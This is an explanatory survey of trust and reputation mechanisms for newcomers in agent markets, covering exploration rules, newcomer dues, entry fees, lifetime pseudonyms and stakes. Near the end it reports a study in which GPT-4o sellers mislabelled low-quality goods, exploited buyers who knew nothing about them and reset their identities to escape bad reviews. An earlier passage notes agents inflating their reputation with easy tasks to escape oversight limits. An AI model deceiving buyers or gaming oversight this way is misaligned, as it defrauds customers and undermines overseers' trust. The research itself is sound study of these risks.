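Here B is the expected utility of the best-rated provider, and S is the average utility that the consumer has observed among providers so far. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the difference between B and S affects the choice. Suppose B is 3 and S is 0 on FIRE's scale from −10 to 10. At a temperature of 3, the consumer tries a stranger 27 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.8 units of utility per round by doing so. At a temperature of 1, it tries a stranger 5 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.14 units.

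The temperature falls over time, so consumers explore widely at first and later rely mostly on what they have learned. This works well for a new trustor if the providers stay in the system. But a new provider that arrives late is at a disadvantage, because established consumers have almost stopped exploring and all the unrated providers share the few remaining trials.

By contrast, EigenTrust always reserves 10 percent of selections for peers with a score of zero. A late arrival therefore has the same chance as an early one, but users also keep risking bad trials after they have found good partners. A bad trial does little harm in file sharing, where a user can delete a corrupt file and download another copy. A buyer who has paid in advance for a week's work cannot recover so easily. Newcomers also share the 10 percent with every other peer whose score is zero, including known cheats.

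*Internet 3.0* (2025) describes a ranking method for AI agents and proves that every newcomer gets a score above zero. However, a newcomer with a tiny score still won't get a trial if trustors hire only from the top of the list.

Language-model agents seem to need an explicit rule for trying peers they know little about. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and the model saw both records before each choice. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. UCB, a standard rule that adds a bonus to the score of any peer with few trials, mostly chose the better peer. In larger tests, telling models to balance exploration against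 using what they knew often worked less well than picking peers at random, while a rule with a built-in bonus improved results.

Newer models may have the same habit. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents decided which candidates to measure rather than whom to hire. Claude Opus 4.7 spent at least 75 percent of its measurements on candidates it had already tested. Across the experiment, too little exploration accounted for at least 89 percent of the gap between the agents' final picks and the best possible ones.

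### One trustor pays and the others learn

Suppose ten trustors share their records, and each has the incumbent from the example and one round left after the current one. If one of them tries the stranger and reports the outcome, the group can expect to gain 10 × 0.042 = 0.42 successes and lose 0.083. But the trustor that runs the trial gains only 0.042 and bears the whole loss, so each waits for another to do it.

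*Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) cites a general result from 1999 by the economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris that self-interested agents explore too little when they share all their information. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) analyses agents that see the whole history but each make only a limited number of choices. An agent with a single choice takes whatever looks best, since it will never use what it learns.

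Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, measured how much human workers lose in earnings when no one tries them out. On oDesk, an online market for remote work, 3,767 people applied for short data-entry jobs at 3 dollars an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and publicly rated their work. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she had hired earned about three times as much as they would have without the job. Their prospects improved as soon as the ratings appeared, but not before, when other employers could see only that someone had hired them, so the ratings seem to have caused the improvement.

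Pallais also estimated that the benefit to the whole market exceeded the cost of the trials, even though the work was useless. That estimate is less certain than the estimated effect on individual workers, because it comes from comparing job categories that the experiment affected to different degrees.

A newcomer can offset the risk of a trial by charging less. In the example, a discount worth 0.083 of a successful job would cover the trustor's expected loss. However, a cheat that plans to deliver nothing can afford a bigger discount than an honest provider, so a low price is weak evidence of quality.

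Another remedy is to control who learns what. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* proposes a scheme that gives agents a reason to do their share of the exploring by choosing which results to share, with whom and when. In *Bayesian Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues (2016) study an operator that knows more than the agents and steers them towards untested options with recommendations they have reason to follow. This could work in a marketplace whose operator sees every transaction, but not in an open system without a central authority. An owner of many agents needs such a scheme less, because what one agent learns benefits the others.

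### Starting with a small job

A trustor can also risk less on the first job. If the trial is a tenth of the usual size, its expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.0083, while the gain from finding a better partner stays the same. The trial is then worthwhile even if only one full-sized round follows.

This assumes that the work can be divided and that the trustee would do large jobs as well as it does small ones. A cheat can easily behave well until a job is valuable enough to be worth cheating on. A trustor that guards against this by counting the small job as a tenth of an outcome also learns less from it. One success then raises the stranger's score only from 0.5 to 0.524, and the stranger needs five successes to move ahead of the incumbent.

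*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes widening an agent's authority as its reputation grows. Agents with a low reputation would face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while those with a high reputation would work with little intervention. According to the paper, however, an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. These are the tasks that the limits would leave open to newcomers.

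### Paying for effort or for results

Burnett and colleagues treat monitoring and payment terms as controls that can make up for a lack of trust. They draw on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about how to pay someone whose effort the payer cannot see.

Suppose a provider can work hard or carelessly. Hard work costs it 2 units and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs 1 unit and succeeds 60% of the time. The provider refuses any job that leaves it with less than 1 unit after costs. A success is worth 12 units to the trustor, which loses 1 unit if the job fails.

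| Arrangement | Payment | What the provider does | Trustor's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 3 | Works carelessly and keeps the difference | 3.8 |
| Pay for results | 3.33 for a success, nothing for a failure | Works hard | 7.7 |
| Monitoring, which costs the trustor 2 | 3 if the provider works hard | Works hard | 5.7 |

The payment of 3.33 leaves the provider with 1 unit on average, so the provider accepts, and it makes hard work no worse for the provider than careless work. A slightly higher payment makes hard work the better choice.

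With a stranger, however, the trustor does not know the provider's success rates at high and low effort. If it assumes 0.5 for both, hard work seems to bring no extra successes, so no payment for results appears to reward it. Paying for results therefore has its own cold-start problem. Monitoring helps because it shows the trustor how hard the provider worked as well as how the job turned out, so the trustor can learn the success rate at each level of effort. To decide whether to monitor, the trustor calculates how much one good outcome and one bad outcome would each change the value of its next decision, and monitors if the larger change exceeds the cost.

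A trustor can also pay a newcomer less money by counting the effect on its reputation as part of its pay, since good work lets the newcomer earn more on its next job. Burnett and colleagues assume that a less trusted provider has to accept a smaller margin to compete. If a rival has a reputation of 0.8 and asks for a margin of 1, they put its expected loss at (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2. A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 can match this only by asking for 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. One success would raise its reputation to 0.667 and its margin to 0.6, while one failure would lower its margin to 0.3.

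The simulation compared these options using 40 trustors and 500 trustees, in groups of ten that disbanded after five rounds. With the simplest strategy, a fee that ignored effort, trustors gained an average of 1.8 units per dealing. When they could pay only for results and could not monitor, they gained about 0 because they never learned how effort affected success. Adding monitoring raised the gain to about 2.4, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6. Trustors monitored less as they gained experience, but they never stopped completely because turnover kept bringing in agents they did not know. A success was worth six times the cost of monitoring, and the benefit of monitoring would shrink if checking the work cost nearly as much as doing it.

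*Supporting Trust Assessment and Decision Making in Coalitions* (2013), a later paper by the same researchers and Nir Oren, discusses such controls for coalitions whose members rely on one another for information.

### One contract for every stranger

A trustor that knows nothing about individual providers can still offer all of them the same terms. Federico Cerutti, Christopher Burnett and Nir Oren proposed such a global contract in *Representative Agents and the Contract Negotiation Cold Start Problem* (2015). The contract is based on a representative agent, an imaginary provider whose chance of each outcome at each level of effort is the average over all providers. The three researchers call this agent the simplest possible stereotype because it puts the whole society in one class.

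They find the contract with a linear programme, a standard method for minimising a total under constraints. Here the total is the sum of payments over all outcomes. The constraints are that the representative agent prefers accepting the contract to refusing it, every payment stays within set limits, and a better outcome always earns more.

In the experiment, a consumer offered a contract to a provider and raised the payments by the smallest possible step after each refusal. Each society had 100 providers of three types, in proportions that made it mostly poor, evenly mixed or mostly competent. The consumer averaged 0 to 8 refusals before acceptance when it started from the global contract, and 32 to 47 when it started from the lowest permitted offer. Starting from a random offer, or from one based on a sample of possible contracts, led to a number in between. A contract based on a sample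 of providers did almost as well as the global contract, which is based on the whole society.

Starting with the lowest offer was an easy strategy to beat. Providers in the experiment valued a success at 50, apart from any payment, and their cheapest effort cost 10, so the lowest permitted payment was −40. The consumer was in effect asking the provider to pay 40 for the job, and most of the refusals came while the consumer was raising its offer towards zero.

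The experiment also counted refusals but did not measure the quality of the work. The linear programme makes the average provider willing to accept, but unlike Burnett and colleagues' contracts, it has no condition that makes hard work the provider's best choice. A provider could accept at once and then do the job badly. The method does not remove the cold start entirely, because somebody has to know or sample what providers can do before averaging it. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that this is a cold-start problem too.

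### What someone has to observe and enforce

Each of these safeguards replaces trust in the stranger with an assumption about what the trustor can see and what it can make the stranger do:

| Safeguard | What the trustor must know or observe | What must be enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Small first job | Whether the small job went well | A limit on the payment or access at risk |
| Monitoring | How hard the provider works, and what effort costs it | Pay that depends on effort |
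| Pay for results | The outcome, the provider's costs, and its success rate at each level of effort | Pay that depends on the outcome |
| Reputational incentive | The provider's reputation and costs, and those of its rivals | Feedback that reaches later customers under the same name |
| Global contract | The outcome, providers' average success rates, and costs and preferences that all providers share | Pay that depends on the outcome |

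In Burnett and colleagues' model, providers report their own costs to the trustor, so a provider that overstates them gets paid more. Every payment scheme also needs someone to carry it out. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a trustor cannot sue a software agent for breach of contract, and proposes that a smart contract hold the money in escrow and release it when the provider meets agreed conditions.

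Escrow works well if a program can check the result, as it can for some calculations, but less well for a report or a design. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that an ordinary smart contract cannot judge the quality of such work and suggests that an AI judge decide whether it passes. Both sides then have to trust the judge, which may have no track record either. Escrow also can only withhold the price of the job. If a failure could cost the trustor more than that, the contract needs a penalty, and a stranger that can disappear will pay it only if it has deposited the money in advance.

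## How to treat newcomers when identities are cheap

Treating newcomers generously encourages whitewashing, in which an agent cheats and then returns under a new name. If every trustor gives each newcomer a trial job and agents can easily take new names, a cheat can collect one trial payment after another. How a market treats newcomers also affects its established members, because it determines how much they lose by cheating and starting again.

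### Starting everyone at the bottom

Huynh and colleagues explain that in SPORAS, a central rating service, every new user starts with the lowest possible reputation, and no user's reputation ever falls below that level. A cheat therefore gains nothing by returning under a new name. SPORAS also gives more weight to recent ratings, so a user who improves can recover under the old name.

These rules put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, as in the file-sharing network with a minimum starting score, and Huynh and colleagues warn that this may discourage them from joining. A user at the minimum also has nothing to lose by behaving badly, since further bad ratings cannot lower its score. Other users can protect themselves only by refusing to deal with anyone at the minimum, but then honest newcomers, who start there, never get a first job.

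### Why trusting newcomers fails

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much distrust of newcomers is unavoidable. They had seen the effects of this distrust in online support groups. In a group for parents of premature babies, one member's stories turned out to be false. A coordinator then checked that members really were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

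Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The table shows what a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains a player 1 point. It costs the partner 2, so each defection lowers the pair's total by 1.

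In each round, every player in a large population plays with a randomly chosen partner. A share α of the players then leaves, and the same number of new players arrives. A public history shows what every name has done, but players can take a new name at any time for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a true newcomer. With a small probability, a player does the opposite of what it intended. All players are equally able to cooperate, so a record matters here only because it gives its owner something to lose.

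If names were permanent, a simple rule would sustain almost full cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player that cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round if it is still in the market, so cheating brings no net gain as long as no more than half of the players leave each round. The average payoff stays close to 1, and only errors reduce it.

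This rule fails when players can change names freely. A player can defect, take a new name and meet a partner who cooperates with newcomers, so the player gains 1 point by cheating and loses nothing later.

Players could instead threaten to defect against everybody forever if anyone defects once. Changing names would not help a cheat then, because the punishment falls on all players. But one error or one malicious player would end cooperation permanently. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds doesn't solve the problem, because in a large population somebody makes an error almost every round, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

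### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay dues". Two veterans with clean records cooperate, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer pays its dues by cooperating even though the veteran defects with probability q. If a player breaks these rules, others always defect against it under its old name, so it takes a new name and pays dues again.

The dues have to be just large enough to make cheating pointless. A veteran that considers cheating compares the following:

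- It gains 1 point immediately.
- With probability 1 − α it is still in the market in the next round, now as a newcomer.
- It then meets a veteran with probability 1 − α. If that veteran defects, the cheat earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2.
- It meets another newcomer with probability α. Had it remained a veteran, it could have collected dues by defecting and earned 2 instead of 1, so it misses out on 1.

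The expected loss is (1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α], which simplifies to q(1 − α)(2 − α). Setting this equal to the gain of 1 gives

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans have to defect against newcomers with probability q = 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58 percent of the time.

The cost to the whole population follows from the same figures. A share 1 − α of the players are veterans, and each meets a newcomer with probability α. Every defection destroys 1 point, so the average loss per player in each round is

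α(1 − α) × 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)) = α / (2 − α)

For α = 0.1 the loss is 0.053, and the average payoff is about 0.947 instead of 1. The table shows how the results change with turnover, leaving out the small effect of errors:

| Share of players replaced each round | How often veterans defect against newcomers | Average payoff per round | Average lifetime loss per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
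| 10% | 58% | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.889 | 0.56 |

With 10 percent turnover, a newcomer loses 1.05 points in its first round compared with full cooperation. If it stays the average ten rounds, it recovers about half of this by collecting dues from later newcomers. The lifetime loss barely depends on turnover, so dues are a minor burden for agents that stay a hundred rounds and a heavy one for agents that stay five. Above about 38 percent turnover, the formula gives a probability greater than 1, so a single round of dues can no longer deter cheating. One of Burnett and colleagues' simulations of stereotypes replaced half of the trustees every round.

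In practice, newcomers' dues take many forms. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but post to established buyers at once. People who trade cards for the game Magic expect the partner without a reputation to send first. New sellers may have to accept lower prices, which work as dues if a cheat must offer the discount again after each change of name.

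Dues also require detailed records. If a newcomer's complaint lowered the veteran's score, as it would in the beta model, collecting dues would ruin the veteran's reputation. The record has to show that the veteran defected against a newcomer, which is allowed. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, found a related limit in a model where players come and go but cannot shed their records. If records show only a player's own actions, justified defections look the same as unjustified ones, which can make cooperation impossible. Recording the partner's action as well is enough to sustain cooperation if players stay for a long time and records contain few errors.

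### Why no rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better than paying dues, even though it seems wasteful to punish true newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. The proof covers turnover below 30 percent. For any fixed average payoff even slightly above 1 − α/(2 − α), it shows that no equilibrium can reach that payoff once errors are rare enough and the population is large enough for errors to occur regularly.

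The proof uses two ideas. First, veterans must on average expect to earn enough more than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and start again as a newcomer. Second, veterans can create this gap with the least total loss by defecting against newcomers. Each defection takes 2 points from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, which opens a gap of 3 points and lowers their combined payoff by 1.

This second idea counts against schemes that start newcomers on small jobs. Such schemes make newcomers worse off without making veterans better off, so they lose more value to create the same gap between the two groups. However, a small first job also limits the damage an incompetent newcomer can do, a benefit the model leaves out because it has no incompetent players.

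Waiving the dues after any round in which nobody cheated would hardly help, because with 1,000 players and a 1 percent error rate, a round without errors occurs only about once in 23,000 rounds. Dues could also rise and fall with the amount of cheating in the previous round, but players in a large population would have little reason to consider their own effect on the dues, since one player's decision barely changes the total.

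The result applies to markets where names are free and histories are public and accurate. It covers only incentives, so a trustor that can tell good newcomers from bad ones by their traits or certificates may do better.

### Whitewashers among cooperators

*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Feldman and Chuang, reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. Each agent follows a fixed strategy instead of calculating what is best for it, and strategies that earn more than average become more common in the next generation.

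Tit-for-tat cooperates with every stranger and afterwards copies the partner's last move. Feldman and Chuang let it compete with whitewashers, which always defect and change their names after every interaction. In their example, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a player that defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Two tit-for-tat agents therefore earn 3 points each per round, but a whitewasher among them earns 5 because every partner takes it for a stranger and cooperates. As a result, whitewashers spread. They still spread if agents cooperate with strangers only some of the time, and are stopped only if agents never cooperate with strangers.

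Charging for names can stop whitewashers, because they buy a new name every round while tit-for-tat agents buy only one. If w is the chance that another round follows, tit-for-tat resists whitewashers when a name costs more than (5 − 3)/w points. When w is 0.9, that is about 2.2 points, slightly more than the 2 points gained by cheating once.

Even when new identities are free, cooperators can spread if they deal with one another often enough. Agents that cooperate with half of all strangers need more than 29 percent of their dealings to be with one another. Agents whose owners know each other might reach that share, but this would not help a newcomer from outside the group.

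Feldman and Chuang also studied agents that share information about one another. These agents, called discriminators, help any agent that helped somebody the last time it had the chance, and they help strangers with a set probability. Discriminators can beat whitewashers only if that probability is below one half, and often it has to be much lower. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, half of the agents are discriminators, they always recognise each other's records, and w is 0.9, the limit under Feldman and Chuang's formula is about 9 percent. Refusing strangers still does harm after the whitewashers have gone, because the remaining agents keep turning away honest newcomers.

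### Charging for a name

Dues are in effect an entry fee that newcomers pay to the veterans they meet. Charging an explicit fee in money avoids the loss from defection, because the money is transferred rather than destroyed. Friedman and Resnick show that a suitable fee makes full cooperation possible again. If the system divides the fees among existing players, a typical player gets its money back over its lifetime. But a player that expects to leave early does not, and players may stay longer than they otherwise would to collect their share.

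If the system keeps the fees, they exclude some honest players. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 points on average. Poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich ones do, so a fee that costs a poor player 1 point costs a rich one only 0.01. A player who cheats gains 1 point, then has a 0.9 chance of having to pay for a new name. To deter rich players, the fee must therefore cost a poor player at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111 points. A poor player would lose 111 points to gain 10, so it stays away. A fee low enough for poor players to join would let rich ones cheat and return repeatedly. AgentValve, whose trusted roots sell newcomers a first link, charges such a fee but also limits how much each newcomer can receive.

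A bond is easier on honest newcomers than an entry fee, because they eventually get their deposit back. But somebody has to decide when a player has misbehaved and should lose its bond. Friedman and Resnick consider this a drawback on the internet, where many people distrust central authorities. An entry fee requires no such decision, because a cheat that needs a new name has to pay the fee again. Newcomers must also have the money for a bond in advance, so bonds, like entry fees, can exclude poor entrants.

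People in a laboratory responded strongly to even a small fee. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015), 236 people at the University of Michigan played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of four. A player earned 25 points if both players cooperated, 10 if both defected, and 30 for defecting against a cooperator. After each round there was a 95 percent chance of another. In some versions of the game, players could hide their identification numbers before each round to keep that round's action off their record. Records were visible either to the whole group or only to players who had met the person.

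| | Only past partners see the record | The whole group sees the record |
|---|---|---|
| Players hid their number when hiding was free | 39.5% of the time | 30.0% of the time |
| Players hid their number when hiding cost 2 points | 3.3% of the time | 2.9% of the time |
| Fall in cooperation when hiding was free, compared with no option to hide | 31.9 percentage points | 18.6 percentage points |

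When hiding cost 2 points, cooperation returned to about the level it had reached when nobody could hide. Defection was still profitable in a single round, since a player who hid and defected against a cooperator earned 28 points instead of the 25 they would have earned by cooperating. Kamei suggests that paying to hide may also have been a clear warning to the partner. When hiding was free and only past partners saw the records, players who hid cooperated 4.9 percent of the time.

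The experiment supports charging for anonymity more than charging for entry. A player with a hidden number had chosen to hide it, so the partner had good reason to be suspicious. In a real market, an agent without a record may be a true newcomer that has hidden nothing, and it would still have to pay the entry fee.

### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution lets players promise never to change their names. An issuer gives each person at most one special pseudonym for a particular market. Players cooperate from the first round with newcomers who hold one and defect against anyone who uses an ordinary name. Everyone then wants the special pseudonym, and since nobody can get a second one, a bad record stays with its owner. The average payoff returns to nearly 1, and poor players can join too because there is no fee.

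The issuer has to know who has already received a pseudonym, but it doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the two apart:

1. The player creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one that lets others check the signatures.
2. The player disguises the public key by multiplying it by a secret random number, signs the request under its real identity and sends it to the issuer.
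3. The issuer checks the identity against its list of past recipients and signs the disguised key.
4. The player removes the random number. What remains is the original public key with a valid signature from the issuer, and this key is the pseudonym.

Friedman and Resnick compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. The issuer could still guess who is behind a pseudonym that appears in the market right after a request, so players should wait a random time before using theirs.

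The method depends on an issuer that can tell people apart. A cheat who persuades others to lend their real identities can obtain several pseudonyms, though most people would be reluctant to lend theirs. Software agents make this harder because an owner can run as many copies of a program as it likes. The issuer would have to count owners instead of programs, but a company might register several legal owners. An open multi-agent system also has no central authority to appoint the issuer. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role and auditing the winner.

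Someone must also decide how large a market one pseudonym should cover. A pseudonym covering all online auctions would make a bad record harder to escape than a pseudonym limited to one kind of toy, but it would also let strangers connect activities that a person wants to keep separate.

A lifetime pseudonym shows that a newcomer has not changed names to escape a bad record in this market, and it gives the newcomer a reason to behave well. But like any proof of identity, it does not show whether the newcomer can do the work.

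### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, cheating always gains 1 point. But a provider known to be reliable attracts more business, so it can gain more by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem, motivated by markets of AI agents where anyone can register a new identity on a system such as ERC-8004.

In their model, a provider's business grows with its average rating and with the length of its record. In every round it chooses between two options:

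- It can work honestly, earn a fee f on each unit of business and decide how much effort to put into the quality of its work.
- It can take a share θ of the money that customers have entrusted to it, pay a cost to restart, and continue with almost no reputation.

The provider values a unit of income in the next round at β today, where β is slightly less than 1. If reputations change very slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

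θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the present value of all the fees that one unit of business will ever earn.

In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, a provider can steal 70 percent of its business and earns a fee of 6 percent. With these values and β at 0.95, the future fees on one unit are worth 1.2, more than the 0.7 the provider could steal, so a growing reputation makes it more careful. With β at 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6. Allowing for a restart cost of 0.05 and a small income afterwards, the provider stays honest while it is small and steals once its business exceeds about 45 percent of the maximum. A trustor that always hires the provider with the best record would then choose the one with the strongest reason to cheat.

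This shows a weakness of fixed dues and entry fees. A charge that deters a small provider may not deter one that can steal far more. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider a stake that grows with the provider's business and that the provider loses if it cheats. In the example with β at 0.9, if the stake is 10 percent of the business and locking up the money costs the provider 3 percent of the stake per round, honesty is more profitable than cheating whatever the size of the business. This also burdens newcomers less than a flat fee, because a provider with little business needs only a small stake.

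The stake also affects providers that would have been honest anyway. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never increases the effort these providers put into their work and may reduce it. Effort brings in more business later, and that business is less profitable if the provider has to lock up more money to handle it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. As with a bond, someone has to establish that the provider cheated before it loses the stake.

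These results come from a model of a single provider that uses illustrative values, not measured ones. It also explains little about how a newcomer gets its first customer. In the model, a provider with no record would get no business, so Gatta and colleagues give newcomers a small initial record.

### Language models as sellers without a history

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models would use a period in which buyers knew nothing about them. They simulated markets of ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds, all played by GPT-4o, an older model. A high-quality product cost 4 dollars to make and sold for 8. A low-quality product cost 2 dollars to make and sold for 3, but a seller could label it as high quality and charge 8. A seller could therefore earn 6 dollars per unit by cheating, but at most 4 by being honest.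 The researchers told sellers to maximise their profit and offered them a way to re-enter the market with a clean reputation.

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers hypothetical questions in every round and kept the answers out of the sellers' memory. When asked to imagine that the market had just opened and buyers could not see their history, sellers chose to exploit the buyers 43.4 percent of the time and to build a reputation with good products the rest of the time. When asked to imagine that fraud had earned them many bad reviews, they chose to reset their identity 63.4 percent of the time. All of them said they would sell low-quality products if the current round were the last.

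The sellers' actions partly matched these answers. Sellers re-entered the market 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. In the runs that Lei and colleagues used to compare market rules, sellers made 48.2 low-quality units in the first round and 10 to 13 in each later round. This drop fits a plan to exploit uninformed buyers, although the count includes products that sellers labelled honestly.

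The answers are weaker evidence of what such sellers would do in a real market. Each question offered only two options, one of them plainly dishonest, and Lei and colleagues ran the market only five times. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product, whatever the seller's ratings. Bad reviews therefore did not reduce sales, and sellers had no financial reason to behave well or to reset their identities. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated in every sale, but GPT-4o did not, so its choices reflected something besides the payoffs.

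In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product, staking 8 dollars on a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for 1 dollar and received the stake if the claim was false. Losing the stake turned the seller's gain of 6 dollars into a loss of 2. Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, while total sales rose from 357 to 462.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the runs with the hypothetical questions, sellers listed an average of 131.6 falsely labelled products without warrants, nearly three times the figure in the comparison. In another set of runs, where sellers could exchange messages and received bad financial news, deceptive sales stayed below ten per run even without warrants. A cheating seller could also have left the warrant off and still sold everything in this market.

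If buyers were more selective, a seller that left off the warrant would lose customers. Lei and colleagues show that buyers could then refuse any claim of high quality that came without a warrant, and honest sellers would have good reason to offer one. A newcomer could offer a warrant with its first sale, because the buyer relies on the stake instead of a record. The newcomer would need the 8 dollars, and the buyer would need a cheap and reliable way to check the product.
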